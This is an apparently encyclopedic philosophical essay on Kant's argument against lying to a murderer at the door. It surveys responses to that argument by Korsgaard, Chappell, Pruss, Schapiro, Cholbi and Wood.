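In a footnote to *On a Supposed Right to Tell Lies from Benevolent Motives* (the title of an older translation), Kant sets aside the ethical question and restricts the essay to duties of right. His main argument can be set out in six steps.

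1. A person who lies does what he can to make people stop believing statements in general.
2. Rights that rest on contracts depend on people believing one another's statements.
3. So a person who lies does what he can to deprive all such rights of their force.
4. To do this is to wrong humanity in general, even if it wrongs no individual.
5. A law of truthfulness with even one exception would be uncertain and useless.
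6. So nobody has a right to lie in a statement he cannot avoid, even to a murderer.

Kant says that the lying householder does wrong "formally, though not materially". The householder takes nothing that belongs to the murderer, but he violates a principle on which everyone's rights depend. In *Between formal wrongs and fatal truths*, a review of Timmermann's book, Sánchez Polo (2026) says that Timmermann takes "humanity" here to mean humankind as a whole rather than the rational capacity in each person. If Timmermann is right, the argument doesn't rest on the Formula of Humanity, and if the argument fails, that doesn't count against the formula.

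The first step is implausible as a prediction. Nobody will stop trusting leases and loans because a householder lied to a murderer, and people who hear about it will understand why he did. *Kein Pardon für die Notlüge* (Keil 2024) similarly objects that Kant underestimates our ability to put lies in context. Kant may not mean it as a prediction, since he says only that the liar destroys trust "so far as in me lies". Perhaps he is asking what would happen if everyone adopted the liar's principle. The argument then depends on what that principle is. People would have little reason to believe one another if everyone lied whenever it suited them. But if people lied only to someone extorting a statement in order to kill, only statements made to killers under threat would lose credibility, and contracts do not depend on those.

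The second step is reasonable, because people who make a contract must be able to believe each other. But the householder is not making a contract with the murderer, so Kant has to explain how an untrue report about a friend's whereabouts threatens the practice of promising. His Doctrine of Right, published eight months before his essay on lying, makes this difficult. There Kant holds that listeners may choose whether to believe a mere untruth, and that people acquire contractual rights only when one party promises and the other accepts. If an untruth outside a contract leaves everyone's rights intact, it is hard to see how it undermines all contracts.

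Kant says that a lie wrongs humanity because it spoils the source of justice itself. If the lie to the murderer does not weaken contracts, it's unclear what humanity has lost. Kant even holds that a formal wrong is much worse than an injustice to an individual, because a person can commit a single injustice without adopting injustice as a principle. This would make the householder's lie worse than an impulsive theft, which few people would accept.

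Kant defends the fifth step by appealing to what a principle is. Constant had suggested that a general principle often needs a "middle principle" to adapt it to circumstances. For example, the principle that people should help to make the laws that bind them can work in a large country only with the further principle of representation. Kant agrees, but insists that middle principles can only specify how to apply a principle and can never make exceptions, which would destroy its universality. He adds that anyone who wants to consider possible exceptions before agreeing to speak truthfully is already a potential liar. But a rule can apply to everybody and still contain an exception, as the law of contract does. Timmermann recounts Adam Smith's discussion of a traveller who promises money to a highwayman to save his life. Smith thought it absurd that a judge should enforce the promise. If courts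 can refuse to enforce extorted promises without making other promises worthless, people can presumably make an exception for extorted statements too.

Timmermann calls the argument "woefully inadequate philosophically" and says Kant took it from Michaelis, nearly half a century after the 1750 pamphlet, to have something to say to Constant. This criticism of the argument does not settle whether its conclusion is true. According to Sánchez Polo, Timmermann also warns that if we relax absolute prohibitions, we risk drawing arbitrary lines or sliding into consequentialism. That worry is more serious than the one about the collapse of contracts, but it would need its own argument.

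Readers of Kant also disagree about how much the duty covers. *Wie lautet die formale Rechtspflicht zur Wahrhaftigkeit* (2025) argues that it applies only to statements one has to make, against those who extend it to all statements or all declarations.

### Who answers for the results

Kant also claims that a liar is legally responsible for whatever results from the lie, even if nobody could have foreseen it. Suppose the householder believes his friend is inside, but the friend has slipped out unnoticed. If the householder says his friend is not there, the murderer may leave, meet the friend outside and kill him. Kant says one could then justly accuse the householder of causing the death, because if he had said what he believed, the neighbours might have caught the murderer while he searched the house. If the householder tells the truth and his friend dies anyway, Kant says he is not legally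 responsible.

This story gives the householder little reason to tell the truth, because he thinks his friend is in the house, and if so, a lie has a better chance of saving him. Timmermann is right that we cannot be sure a lie will protect anyone. In Jean-Paul Sartre's story *The Wall*, a man's false statement leads his enemies to the person they are hunting. But we also cannot be sure what will happen if we tell the truth.

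Kant's claim makes more sense as a view about which results we can attribute to a person. In *Die Pflicht nicht zu lügen*, Babić takes Kant to mean that a liar answers for every result of the lie, while someone who tells the truth answers only for foreseeable results, and especially for those he intended. But the friend's death is a foreseeable result of telling the murderer where he is, so Kant needs a further distinction, between harming people and wronging them, to clear the truthful householder. The householder's answer harms his friend but doesn't wrong him, because the harm counts as an accident. The householder had a duty to tell the truth if he spoke at all, so he was not free to choose and did not freely do the harm.

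This reasoning assumes that the householder had no right to lie, so it cannot support that conclusion. If he did have that right, he would be choosing to expose his friend by telling the truth. And if he lied and his friend died through bad luck, he would not be liable, because he had done nothing wrong. In Kant's view, a well-meant lie becomes punishable only by accident. Two householders could therefore tell the same lie for the same reason, and only the one whose lie happened to lead to harm would have to answer for it in court.

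Kant applies a similar rule in a passage from the Doctrine of Virtue that Ramsauer (2026) reprints in *Kant's Casuistical Questions*. A master tells his servant to say "not at home" if a certain person calls. The servant obeys, and the master slips away and commits a serious crime, which the guard sent to arrest him would otherwise have prevented. Kant says the servant is guilty too, because he violated a duty to himself by lying and his own conscience holds him responsible for the results (6:431).

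This verdict is harsh. The servant was following an order to use a common social formula, and Kant doesn't suggest that he knew about the crime. But Kant is talking about conscience, not legal liability, and he doesn't say that the servant is as guilty as his master. We can also blame the servant for misleading the guard without agreeing that all liars must answer for everything that follows from their lies.

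### Lying as a wrong to oneself

In the Doctrine of Virtue, Kant calls lying the greatest violation of a person's duty to himself as a moral being (6:429). Bacin (2013), in *The Perfect Duty to Oneself Merely as a Moral Being*, explains that Kant reaches this view by ruling out the usual objections to lying. A lie may harm other people, but that breaches a duty to them and doesn't explain what is wrong with lying as such. It may also damage the liar's reputation, but that is only imprudent. Kant's moral objection is to the liar's decision to present thoughts that are not his own.

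Kant argues that speech has the natural purpose of communicating thoughts, and that a liar uses it against that purpose. Many commentators find this argument weak, since it's unclear why the natural purpose of a capacity should bind us. Bacin thinks Kant's main argument is about what Kant calls the inner lie. One of Kant's examples is a man who professes belief in a future judge of the world without having it, because he thinks the belief could be useful. Another is a man who tells himself that he reveres God's law when he only fears punishment (6:430).

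Most readers take an inner lie to be self-deception. Bacin reads it more broadly, as the dishonour that any liar incurs in his own eyes. On his account, a liar adopts a maxim that he cannot admit to his conscience, and puts on a false identity to escape its judgement. Every lie to others therefore involves an inner lie, and the liar damages the capacity for honest self-judgement that he needs to act on principle at all.

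This may be true of a man who cheats his customers and tells himself that it's just business. It is less convincing about the householder, who can admit to himself that he is lying to save his friend and may be proud of it. In *Methods of Ethics*, the classic work of Victorian moral philosophy, Sidgwick compares Kant's statement that a lie annihilates human dignity with the code of honour among gentlemen. That code also treats lying as degrading, but it condemns only selfish lies, especially those told out of fear, and sometimes seems to require a lie.

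The duty to oneself not to lie is stricter than the duty of right in the essay. It applies to everything a person declares, whether or not he could have kept silent. Kant does not excuse a lie because it is harmless, or because someone tells it out of good nature or for a really good end (6:430). He remarks that the Bible traces the first crime to a lie and not to Cain's murder of his brother (6:431). Because this duty has nothing to do with contracts, no objection to the argument against Constant affects it. A Kantian who wants to permit the householder's lie has to answer the Doctrine of Virtue as well as the essay.

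Kant seems to hesitate only in the "casuistical questions" that follow his discussion. He asks whether it is a lie to end a letter with "your obedient servant", and comments that nobody is deceived by it. He also imagines an author who asks a reader's opinion of his work and will take the slightest hesitation as an insult. Kant asks whether the reader may say what the author wants to hear, but doesn't answer.

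Ramsauer explains that some scholars think Kant left such questions open, while others think that they have definite answers or that he was testing whether students had understood the duty. Ramsauer himself thinks Kant wanted to show his readers the difficulties of moral life, above all the temptation to reason our way out of a duty. If so, the question about the author may be a warning to readers who would like to flatter him. Kant also argued against polite lies in his lectures of the early 1790s (27:701), so the closing formula of a letter may be all he was willing to allow. In his questions about lying, Kant never asks whether one may lie to save a life.

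## Arguments that Kant's principles permit lying to a murderer

According to Wood, most Kantians who have written about lying have tried to distance themselves from Kant's more extreme statements, usually by claiming that his principles do not commit him to them. The best-known such argument is Korsgaard's. She accepts that Kant condemned lying to the murderer, but argues that the Formula of Universal Law permits it while the Formula of Humanity forbids it. She concludes that a Kantian theory needs special principles for dealing with evil.

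### The lie as a universal law

Most lies fail the universal law test as Korsgaard reads it, because they would not achieve their purpose if everyone told them. A lie usually works only if the listener believes it, and we believe what people say in a given setting because people in that setting usually say what they think. If everyone lied there, nobody would believe the lies. Untrue funny stories are an exception, because they can amuse people who know they are untrue.

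The murderer case is different because, as Korsgaard imagines it, the murderer is already deceiving the householder. He asks for the friend as if he had an ordinary reason for wanting to see him. He can expect an honest answer only if he thinks the householder does not know his plan, but the householder has found out.

1. The householder's maxim is to lie to a murderer in order to keep him from his victim.
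2. Suppose that everyone acts on this maxim, and that murderers know this.
3. This murderer thinks the householder does not know that he is a murderer.
4. So he does not expect the householder to lie to him, and he believes the answer.
5. The lie therefore still works when everyone tells such lies, and the maxim passes.

Korsgaard gets the same result from a test in Kant's *Perpetual Peace* (1795), under which a maxim fails if announcing it in advance would defeat its purpose. Householders could announce that they will lie to murderers, and a murderer who thought nobody had found him out would still believe them. A murderer who suspected that they knew would look for his victim some other way. She adds that householders should announce a policy of saying whatever will hide the truth, because if they always said the opposite of the truth, a murderer could reverse their answers.

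A murderer might also ask his question without giving a reason. Korsgaard counts this as deception if he knows that the householder will assume an innocent reason, such as a family emergency, and would not answer otherwise. She thinks that people in our culture rarely ask strangers for anything but the time or directions without explaining why.

Christine Korsgaard writes that the murderer's deception has put him in a "morally unprotected position". She admits that the householder's maxim "did not so much pass as evade universalization".

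The argument relies on the murderer's false belief about what the householder knows, not on his evil purpose, so it covers more cases than it first seems to. Suppose the murderer sends a boy who knows nothing of the plan to ask where the friend is. If the householder lies to the boy, the murderer will believe the boy's report for the same reason as before, so the lie would still work even if everyone told it. But the boy has deceived nobody, so we cannot say that he gave up his protection against being lied to.

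### Why the Formula of Humanity forbids every lie

Korsgaard reads the Formula of Humanity as a test of whether other people could agree to what we are doing to them. They can agree only if they know what is happening and have some power over it. An action fails the test if it would become a different kind of action once the other person knew about it and could stop it. Theft fails because an owner who knowingly lets someone take a thing is giving it away. Lying fails, as the borrower's false promise did, because it works only on someone who does not know they are being lied to.

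Some people object that a person could agree in advance to be deceived. Korsgaard considers a patient who says to her doctor, "don't tell me if I am fatally ill, even if I ask". This patient has agreed to remain uninformed, not to be deceived. If she asks later, she cannot be certain that the doctor's answer is true.

Coercion fails the test for a similar reason, since it leaves the other person powerless. Korsgaard calls coercion and deception "the roots of all evil". She thinks Kant found lying so horrifying because a liar treats another person's reason as a machine to be operated. The ideal behind the ban is that we should give people the facts and let them decide for themselves. Even tidying up an anecdote to get the reaction we want falls short of it. People who reason badly or act wrongly are still owed this treatment. The formula therefore forbids the householder's lie, which manipulates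 the murderer's reason just as a false promise manipulates a lender's.

This account also offers a reason for Kant's claim that liars must answer for the results of their lies. If we tell people the facts, they are responsible for what they do next. A liar takes that decision away from them, so he is responsible for the results, at least in his own conscience. Unlike Kant's argument in the essay, this one does not assume that the householder had no right to lie. Korsgaard points out that it also leaves him free to decide that the risk is worth taking.

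If the right test of whether we use someone merely as a means is whether they could consent to how we treat them, then Kant's ban on lying comes from an ideal of how people should treat each other, and we cannot dismiss it as a fondness for rules.

### A theory with two levels

Kant regarded his formulas as versions of a single law. Korsgaard abandons this claim but still thinks the formulas express the same idea. A person who breaks the Formula of Universal Law treats his own reasons as weightier than other people's exactly similar reasons, and so fails to respect their humanity. Every breach of the Formula of Universal Law is therefore a breach of the Formula of Humanity, but the reverse does not hold, so the Formula of Humanity is stricter.

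Korsgaard takes the structure of her theory from Rawls, who separates ideal theory from non-ideal theory in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). Ideal theory describes a perfectly just society, assuming that everyone acts justly and that conditions are favourable. Non-ideal theory covers what to do when these assumptions are false.

Rawls also has two conceptions of justice. Under the general conception, society must distribute all goods equally unless an unequal distribution benefits everyone, especially those who get least. The stricter special conception requires equal liberty and opportunity and does not let anyone trade them for wealth. In a country so poor that equal liberties would be an empty formality, Rawls allows some temporary inequality if it helps to create the conditions for real liberty. The special conception then becomes a goal, but society must always follow the general conception.

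In Korsgaard's theory, the Formula of Universal Law corresponds to the general conception, and the Formula of Humanity and the kingdom of ends correspond to the special one. She argues that we should live up to the Formula of Humanity in everyday life, but may treat it as a goal instead when living up to it would make us tools of evil, as long as we never break the Formula of Universal Law.

Even when evil limits our options, the ideal helps us choose among them. For example, Korsgaard thinks that if the householder could kick the murderer off the porch without seriously hurting him, this would be "cleaner" than lying to him, because it treats him more like a human being. She cites Cardinal Newman, who suggested knocking the man down and calling the police.

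Korsgaard prefers this theory to the common view that we may break moral rules when following them would be very bad. That view sets no threshold for how bad the results must be, and if very bad results justify breaking a rule, it is hard to say why slightly bad ones do not. She also draws on Bernard Williams, a British critic of utilitarianism, who argued that for a consequentialist no act is so savage that it could never be right, and that a consequentialist who does something savage for the best has no reason to regret it. Kant's theory avoids this, but it lets the householder say that he has told the truth and the murder is not his responsibility, which Korsgaard finds "grotesque". On her theory, he can do the right thing by lying and still regret having fallen short of the ideal.

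Korsgaard's theory leaves some vagueness, because we still have to decide when honesty would make us tools of evil. A murderer is an easy case, but a landlord who asks questions to evict a family unfairly is harder. She accepts that applying such a theory takes judgement. On what matters most, she keeps Kant's priorities, which put justice before the pursuit of obligatory ends and respect before benevolence. She relies on the Formula of Universal Law to keep the theory from sliding into consequentialism, so any weakness in that formula would weaken the theory.

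Korsgaard explains that Kant's answer to the problem of evil was religious. He thought we may hope that God has arranged nature so that our good actions help to bring about a kingdom of ends, even when they seem to do the opposite. Instead of relying on this hope, she changes what we should do, and so gives up Kant's claim that we must act as members of a kingdom of ends whatever others do. She finds some support for the change in his political writings. Kant thought that nations should aim at peace, but he did not require them to be pacifists. He proposed laws of war that keep a later peace possible, and Korsgaard wants similar laws for individuals.

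### Reasons to lie, and the disguised philanthropist

The argument so far shows only that the householder may lie. Most people think he ought to lie, and Korsgaard gives two reasons why they may be right.

The first is the duty of mutual aid, which is an imperfect duty. On her view, imperfect duties give way to perfect ones, so this duty could not justify a lie that was otherwise impermissible. But if the lie is already permissible, the duty gives the householder a reason to tell it, and in such an emergency may require him to.

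The second reason is self-respect. The murderer is counting on the householder to be predictably honest. Korsgaard thinks the householder owes it to the humanity in his own person not to let anyone use his honesty for evil, and she would make this a perfect duty of virtue. Kant does not list such a duty, but he does tell people not to let others trample on their rights with impunity (6:436).

This second reason bears on the Doctrine of Virtue, where Kant condemns lying as a violation of a duty to oneself. Korsgaard finds a duty to oneself that favors lying to the murderer, but she does not show that Kant was wrong about the duty not to lie. She explains why lying is wrong by what the liar does to the listener, while Kant explains it by what the liar does to himself. He would say that a person cannot protect his dignity by lying.

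Both of Korsgaard's reasons for lying are duties of virtue, so a court could not punish a householder who told the truth. She thinks he would act badly but would not be an accessory to the murder, which only the murderer commits.

She then tests her argument on a case suggested by the philosopher John Koethe. A man comes to the door and says he is taking a survey. In fact he is a philanthropist using the survey to find people who meet certain criteria, so that he can give them money. You know this, and you do not meet the criteria, but you could get money by lying.

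The universal law argument permits you to lie to the disguised philanthropist. He thinks you do not know what he is doing, so he would believe you even if everyone lied to disguised philanthropists. Korsgaard accepts this result. She says he is being underhanded, and that if he hides his purpose because he expects people to lie, he is wrong to assume that they will behave badly. But she thinks you have no good reason to lie to him, since Kant recognises no duty to promote one's own happiness and nobody would tell this lie out of self-respect. She thinks it would be best to tell him that you know what he is doing, and that this would also be the best way to deal with a murderer if it would work.

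Korsgaard's argument depends on the murderer's methods, not his purposes. She sees this as an advantage because it does not let us lie to people just because we disapprove of their aims. Even so, the permission to lie to the philanthropist is hard to accept, since the money you take would have gone to someone who met his criteria and who has deceived nobody.

### The murderer who hides nothing

Richard Chappell, in *Korsgaard's "Inquiring Murderer" problem* (2010), imagines a Nazi who knocks, makes no secret of what he wants, and asks whether the man looking out of the upstairs window is a Jew. If everyone lied to people like him, the Nazi would know it and would not believe the answer, so a maxim of lying to him fails Korsgaard's test. Korsgaard says in a note that if the murderer announces his intentions, the householder can only refuse to answer. Chappell replies that the Nazi will then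 search the house, so refusing effectively condemns the man to death. He finds this no better than Kant's original verdict.

Eighteenth-century discussions also usually feature an open murderer. Timmermann quotes a children's story of 1792 in which a captain storms in, sword in hand, looking for a servant he suspects of stealing his dog. He also quotes an anonymous Kantian who describes a terrified man asking for a hiding place and a furious stranger running in after him with a drawn sword. The anonymous author thinks one must deny that the man is there, but reports that other Kantians disagree. Kant's followers were therefore arguing about what his principles implied before he published his own answer.

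Timmermann objects to making the right to lie depend on the murderer's dishonesty. He asks why we may lie to a dishonest murderer but not to an honest one, when the victim is in as much danger either way.

Korsgaard has a partial reply that Chappell does not quote. Right after advising the householder to refuse, she adds that he may lie if the murderer extorts an answer by force. This is the situation Kant describes, in which the householder cannot avoid answering. Under the Formula of Humanity, she argues, we do not have to submit to being used as a means, so we may resist lies with lies, and force with either force or lies. In the lectures, Kant calls a lie told in such circumstances "a weapon of defense".

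This reply covers Kant's version of the case but does not fit the rest of Korsgaard's theory. She says that the Formula of Universal Law binds us even in the worst circumstances. If everyone lied to armed men who demanded an answer, they would ignore what they heard, and the lie would fail. Her note therefore permits a lie that that formula seems to forbid. The table sets out her advice in four cases.

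| Who is asking | Would the lie work if everyone told it? | Korsgaard's advice |
|---|---|---|
| A murderer who hides his purpose | Yes | Lie |
| A philanthropist who pretends to take a survey | Yes | Tell him you know |
| An open murderer who does not force an answer | No | Refuse to answer |
| An open murderer who forces an answer | No | You may lie |

One commenter on Chappell's post suggested describing the householder's purpose as only to avoid giving the murderer information. Universal lying wouldn't defeat that purpose, because nobody's answers would then tell murderers anything. Chappell replied that this is not enough if the murderer will search upstairs unless someone convinces him that the victim is elsewhere. The householder then has to deceive him, and the maxim fails again. Another commenter suggested that a man who forces his way into a house loses his protection just as a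 deceiver does. Chappell found this sensible but saw no room for it in Korsgaard's theory. Her note on extorted answers shows that she would welcome the conclusion, but she could reach it only by letting the right of self-defence override the universal law test.

### The liar's real maxim

The case of the open murderer does not affect Korsgaard's argument about the secretive one. But Pruss (2000), in *Kantian Maxims and Lying*, argues that the Formula of Universal Law also forbids lying to the secretive murderer. If everyone lied to murderers, almost all murderers would know it. The man at the door knows he is a murderer, so he could infer that the householder would lie to him, whatever he thinks the householder knows about him.

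Korsgaard's argument works if the householder's maxim is to lie to people he believes to be murderers. The murderer thinks the householder does not take him for a murderer, so he expects the truth. But Pruss argues that the householder's maxim is simply to lie to murderers, because the householder reasons from the fact that this man is a murderer, not from his own beliefs. Maxims express what we value, and a person who values learning from the wise, for example, does not value learning from people she merely thinks are wise.

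Pruss supports this with two examples. In one, a philanthropist wants to fund worthwhile research but cannot tell it from quackery. If we want to help her carry out her maxim, we should correct her mistakes. This makes sense if her maxim is to support worthwhile research, but not if it is to support whatever she believes to be worthwhile.

The other example is a drug that cures a common and unpleasant disease but kills people who have a rarer one. Even good doctors mistake the rarer disease for the common one. A doctor who knows that a patient has the common disease may prescribe the drug. But suppose her maxim is to prescribe it, for the good of humankind, to anyone she thinks she knows has the common disease. If every doctor did that, the deaths would outweigh the relief, and the maxim would defeat its own purpose. Pruss concludes that if we include the agent's beliefs in a maxim before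 testing it, we will condemn acceptable acts.

The householder also cannot choose the more convenient maxim. If he could, Pruss says, a man could justify killing a noisy neighbour by adding the neighbour's exact height and weight to his maxim, so that it applied to nobody else.

Pruss is right that the householder cares about whether the man is a murderer. But Kant's own example is evidence against leaving beliefs out of the maxim. The borrower's maxim in the *Groundwork* applies when he believes he is short of money, and Kant keeps the reference to belief when he turns the maxim into a law (4:422).

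Pruss's objection also depends on a strange imaginary world in which people lie to every murderer, whether or not they know he is one. People can't deliberately lie to murderers they haven't recognised, but Pruss answers that Kant asks us to imagine the maxim as a law of nature, so natural causes would make them lie. Yet when we test the borrower's maxim, we imagine people who see that they need money and decide to make a false promise. If we imagine householders in the same way, they will lie only to murderers they have recognised. A murderer who thinks nobody has recognised him will then believe them, and Korsgaard's argument succeeds even with the maxim Pruss prefers.

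If Pruss is nevertheless right, the two formulas agree about lying, and the two-level theory loses its main example. He can keep all of Kant's position. He leaves readers to accept that lying is always wrong, argue that some apparent lies are not lies, or reject Kantian ethics.

### Whether the formulas can have different authority

In *Reassessing the foundation of Korsgaard's approach to ethics*, Samuel Kahn questions whether the two-level theory fits with Korsgaard's later work. In her later books, she defends Kant's formulas as standards that we are committed to simply by acting, just as anyone trying to build a house must be trying to build something that gives shelter. She gives separate arguments of this kind for the Formula of Universal Law and the Formula of Humanity. Kahn asks why the householder should follow the Formula of Universal Law when the two conflict, if everyone who acts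 is committed to both.

Kahn considers an answer based on Korsgaard's claim that every breach of the Formula of Universal Law also breaches the Formula of Humanity, but not the reverse. This might show that the Formula of Universal Law is more basic. But in *The Sources of Normativity* (1996), Korsgaard says that her argument for that formula shows only that a free will must act on some law. An egoist satisfies this requirement, and so does a wanton who treats each passing desire as a reason. On this reading the formula rules out nothing, so it cannot mark the point at which morality becomes "uncompromising", which the two-level theory requires it to do. Kahn suggests that Korsgaard must have more than one interpretation of each formula.

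A Kantian could avoid the inconsistency by keeping the two-level theory and defending the formulas in some other way. Korsgaard may also have an answer to Kahn's first question. In *Self-Constitution* (2009), she treats bad actions as defective actions that fail to unify the person who performs them. She could say the householder's lie is also defective, which would fit her view that he should regret it. But she would still have to explain why he ought to choose a defective action when an honest answer is available.

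### Lies and force in Korsgaard's later paper

In a later paper, *What's Wrong With Lying?*, Korsgaard gives much the same account of why lying is wrong. She contrasts it with the views of intuitionists, who think lying is wrong just because it is lying, and consequentialists, who think it is wrong because it does harm. On the Kantian view, each person has a right to decide about her own life, and a liar takes that decision away from her.

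The paper is mostly about lies told for the listener's own good. Korsgaard sets aside lies that protect a third person, so she neither repeats nor withdraws her verdict on lying to the murderer. She mentions neither the two-level theory nor the claim that Kant's formulas disagree. In 1986 she explained exceptions by saying that the Formula of Humanity was not designed for dealing with evil and did not apply there. Now she says that the Kantian reason against lying is always in force, "even if it is sometimes overridden".

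Korsgaard thinks we may lie to someone for her own good only where we could also use force on her, as with small children or adults too insane or drunk to reason. She tells of a doctor who told a patient that he would probably die of a terrible illness. The patient went home and killed himself, and the doctor resolved not to tell patients the truth about such matters again. Korsgaard thinks this may have been the wrong lesson. The patient may have had good reasons for his choice, and the doctor's disagreement is no evidence that the patient was incompetent to make it.

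Her comparison of lies with force suggests a simpler argument about the murderer, though she does not make it. She writes that lies and force are wrong "in exactly the same way". If so, we may presumably lie to protect someone wherever we may use force to protect them. The householder may use force to prevent the murder, so he may lie, whether or not the murderer has been open about his plans. A philanthropist's fake survey does not justify using force on him, so it does not justify lying to him either. This argument resolves both of the cases that cause difficulties for the 1986 paper.

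Kant would reject the comparison between lying and using force. He holds that we may use force to remove an obstacle to someone's freedom (6:231), but he denies that we have any right to lie for the same purpose. His argument from contract is weak, however, so the comparison seriously challenges his verdict as a matter of right. It is a weaker reply to the claim that a liar wrongs himself.

### When honesty becomes a sham

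Schapiro (2003), in *Compliance, Complicity, and the Nature of Nonideal Conditions*, offers Kantians a different way to allow exceptions. She compares morality to a game and distinguishes two ways of failing to comply with its rules: transgression, in which someone breaks a rule but is still playing, and subversion, in which someone undermines the game itself.

If your opponent in a chess game makes an illegal move, you can object and carry on, and the rules still bind you both. But if he is moving the pieces only to keep you at the table while his friend robs your house, there is no longer a real game, and you do nothing wrong as a chess player by sweeping the pieces aside.

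Schapiro thinks the murderer has subverted the practice on which honesty depends. We tell each other the truth as part of a shared practice in which each person's reason counts. The murderer takes part only to kill someone, which makes the practice a sham. A truthful answer would look like honesty but would lack the point that makes honesty a duty, and the householder would become complicit by giving it. In *Kantian rigorism and mitigating circumstances* (2006), she argues more generally that actions can be right or wrong "in themselves" and still become corrupted in non-ideal circumstances.

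On Korsgaard's theory, the householder's lie violates a valid ideal, and we need a second level of principles to explain why he may tell it. Schapiro thinks the murderer's conduct changes what it means to answer him truthfully, so the householder no longer has a duty to do so. Her argument doesn't require the two formulas to conflict, or depend on what would happen if everyone lied. It also seems to apply to a murderer who is open about his purpose, since a man who demands an answer at sword point is not inviting anyone to reason with him.

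But it isn't obvious that the murderer has subverted the practice of truth-telling. He needs it to work, because he learns where his victim is only if the householder answers honestly. He may be exploiting the practice rather than abandoning it, in which case it survives and the householder is still bound by it. Schapiro can reply that the murderer is using the practice normally only if its sole purpose is to let people get information. If we tell the truth so that people can live together on terms they could all accept, he is just pretending to take part.

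The second view is more plausible, but it may permit too many lies. A salesman who asks about your worries in order to exploit them isn't treating you as an equal either, but few people would say you may therefore tell him any lie you like. Schapiro needs to say how badly someone must abuse the practice before the duty no longer applies. Defenders of her view include Saarloos (2018), in *Kantian Rigorism Revised*, a student thesis on the murderer case.

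Schapiro keeps Kant's view that good results alone do not make an action right. She gives up his claims that we owe truthfulness to everyone regardless of how they behave and that the moral law still binds us fully when others ignore it.

### Lying to save a life as a duty

In *The Murderer at the Door: What Kant Should Have Said* (2009), the American philosopher Michael Cholbi argues that the householder must lie. He starts from the duty to preserve one's own life. Nagata's master's thesis, *Saying "No" Truthfully* (2025), describes Cholbi's argument as extending this duty.

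Cholbi argues that if an unjust attacker will kill you unless you lie to him, your duty of self-preservation can require you to lie. This duty rests on the value of your life as a rational being, and other people's lives have the same value. So if you must lie to save yourself from an unjust attack, you must also, other things being equal, lie to save another innocent person.

Cholbi's argument avoids a weakness in Korsgaard's. She says that mutual aid is only an imperfect duty, so it has no force unless the lie is already permissible. Cholbi appeals to a duty that Kant counts as perfect, so a Kantian cannot dismiss it in the same way. Cholbi's argument also does not depend on whether the murderer hides his purpose.

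The first step is open to doubt, because Kant's perfect duty forbids killing oneself, and a person who tells the truth and is then murdered has not killed himself. Kant also thinks that we must sometimes accept death. In the *Critique of Practical Reason* (1788), he imagines a prince who threatens to hang a man unless the man gives false evidence against an honest person, and Kant thinks the man will recognise that he ought to refuse (5:30). The example shows that, for Kant, the duty of self-preservation does not justify every lie that would save one's life. It does not refute Cholbi, because the false evidence would harm an innocent person, while a lie to the murderer would save one.

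Moving from duties to oneself to duties to others is also difficult. A duty not to kill oneself corresponds to a duty not to kill other people, and the householder does not kill his friend by telling the truth. Rescuing people normally falls under the imperfect duty to help them. To show that rescue is a strict duty, Cholbi needs a strict duty to defend one's own life, not only a ban on suicide. But if we have such a duty because rational beings matter, it is hard to see why it should apply only to ourselves.

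Cholbi also needs to explain what happens to the duty not to lie. Kant denies that duties can conflict, but he allows that their grounds can, in which case the stronger ground prevails (6:224). A defender of Cholbi could say that the ground for saving a life is stronger than the ground for telling the truth. *The Metaphysics of Morals* does not say how to compare the two, and someone who simply judges that life matters more is reasoning much as Ross would. *A Theory of Human Dignity* (2021) openly treats the case as a moral dilemma and applies a hierarchy of broadly Kantian principles to it.

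Cholbi keeps more of Kant's system of duties than Korsgaard does, including the duty to preserve oneself, and does not need a second level of principles for dealing with evil. But he gives up the absolute ban on lying. He also has to reject Kant's view that a liar throws away his dignity, at least when the lie is the only way to stop a murder.

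## Readings that narrow what the ban on lying covers

A Kantian can also keep the absolute ban on lying and argue that it covers fewer statements than most readers think. Allen Wood is the best-known defender of the view that what the householder tells the murderer is not a lie in Kant's sense. Several philosophers of law have developed the idea that Kant was discussing only how the law should treat the householder's statement.

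### Wood on lies and declarations

Wood (2011), in *Kant and the right to lie*, treats "lie" as a technical term for an intentional untruth that violates a duty, especially a duty of right. On his reading, an intentional untruth that violates no duty of right is only a falsification. Lying is then wrong by definition, just as murder is if "murder" means wrongful killing. But we cannot tell from the definition which untruths are lies, so people who accept it can be as strict or as lenient about honesty as they like.

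Wood uses another technical term, "declaration", to identify which untruths violate a duty of right. A declaration is a statement whose truthfulness other people are entitled to rely on. Sworn testimony is the clearest example, and a warranty in a contract is another. Kant also counts a solemn profession of religious faith, so a declaration need not have legal consequences. Wood reads Kant as holding that an untruthful declaration is always a lie.

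This makes Kant's argument from contract easier to defend. On Wood's reading, courts and contracts exist to secure people's freedom, and they can do so only if people are entitled to rely on certain statements, so truthfulness in those statements is one of the rules of the practice. Wood does not take Kant to be predicting that one lie will destroy people's trust in contracts. Kant writes elsewhere that no universal law could let statements count as proof and yet be deliberately untrue (5:44). This is a good reason to require honesty from witnesses, but it does not extend to everything people say to each other.

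A murderer can rarely require a formal declaration about who is in the house, because he has no more authority than any other stranger. If the householder misleads him, Wood says, that is a falsification and violates nobody's right. If the murderer extorts a declaration by force, the untruth is a "necessary lie", which Kant permitted in his early lectures. Lying to the murderer would therefore be wrong only if the householder had to make a declaration that nobody was extorting from him, and Wood doubts that this could ever happen. He concludes that Kant's principle is sound, and that Kant's mistake was to accept Constant's example as an illustration of it.

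Kant's description of the case does not fit this account well. He writes that someone "unjustly compels" the householder to speak, but still says that an untruth would be wrong (8:426). Wood denies that the murderer has forcibly extorted the declaration, but if Timmermann is right that the murderer is threatening to kill the householder, then he has extorted it. Kant also came to deny that necessary lies are permissible, as in his lectures on education, published in 1803 (9:490).

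Timmermann also disagrees with Wood about the word "declaration". He thinks Kant uses it in the essay in the same sense as Alexander Baumgarten, a German philosopher whose textbooks Kant taught from. In that sense, a speaker makes a declaration whenever he reveals what is in his mind, so an ordinary answer to the murderer would count. Wood can point to many passages where Kant uses the word for testimony and contracts. But Wood also notes that Kant sometimes calls a declaration "solemn" to emphasise its special significance, which Kant would have less need to do if every declaration were already special.

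Kant's example of the servant also gives the narrower reading little support. Wood thinks the guard who asks whether the master is at home may be in a position to demand a declaration, and Birondo follows him in treating this as a quasi-legal exchange. But Kant presents the example as a matter of ethics and blames the servant for violating a duty to himself. Wood also supposes that Constant was adapting this example, but that cannot be right, because Constant's pamphlet appeared before the Doctrine of Virtue came out in August 1797.

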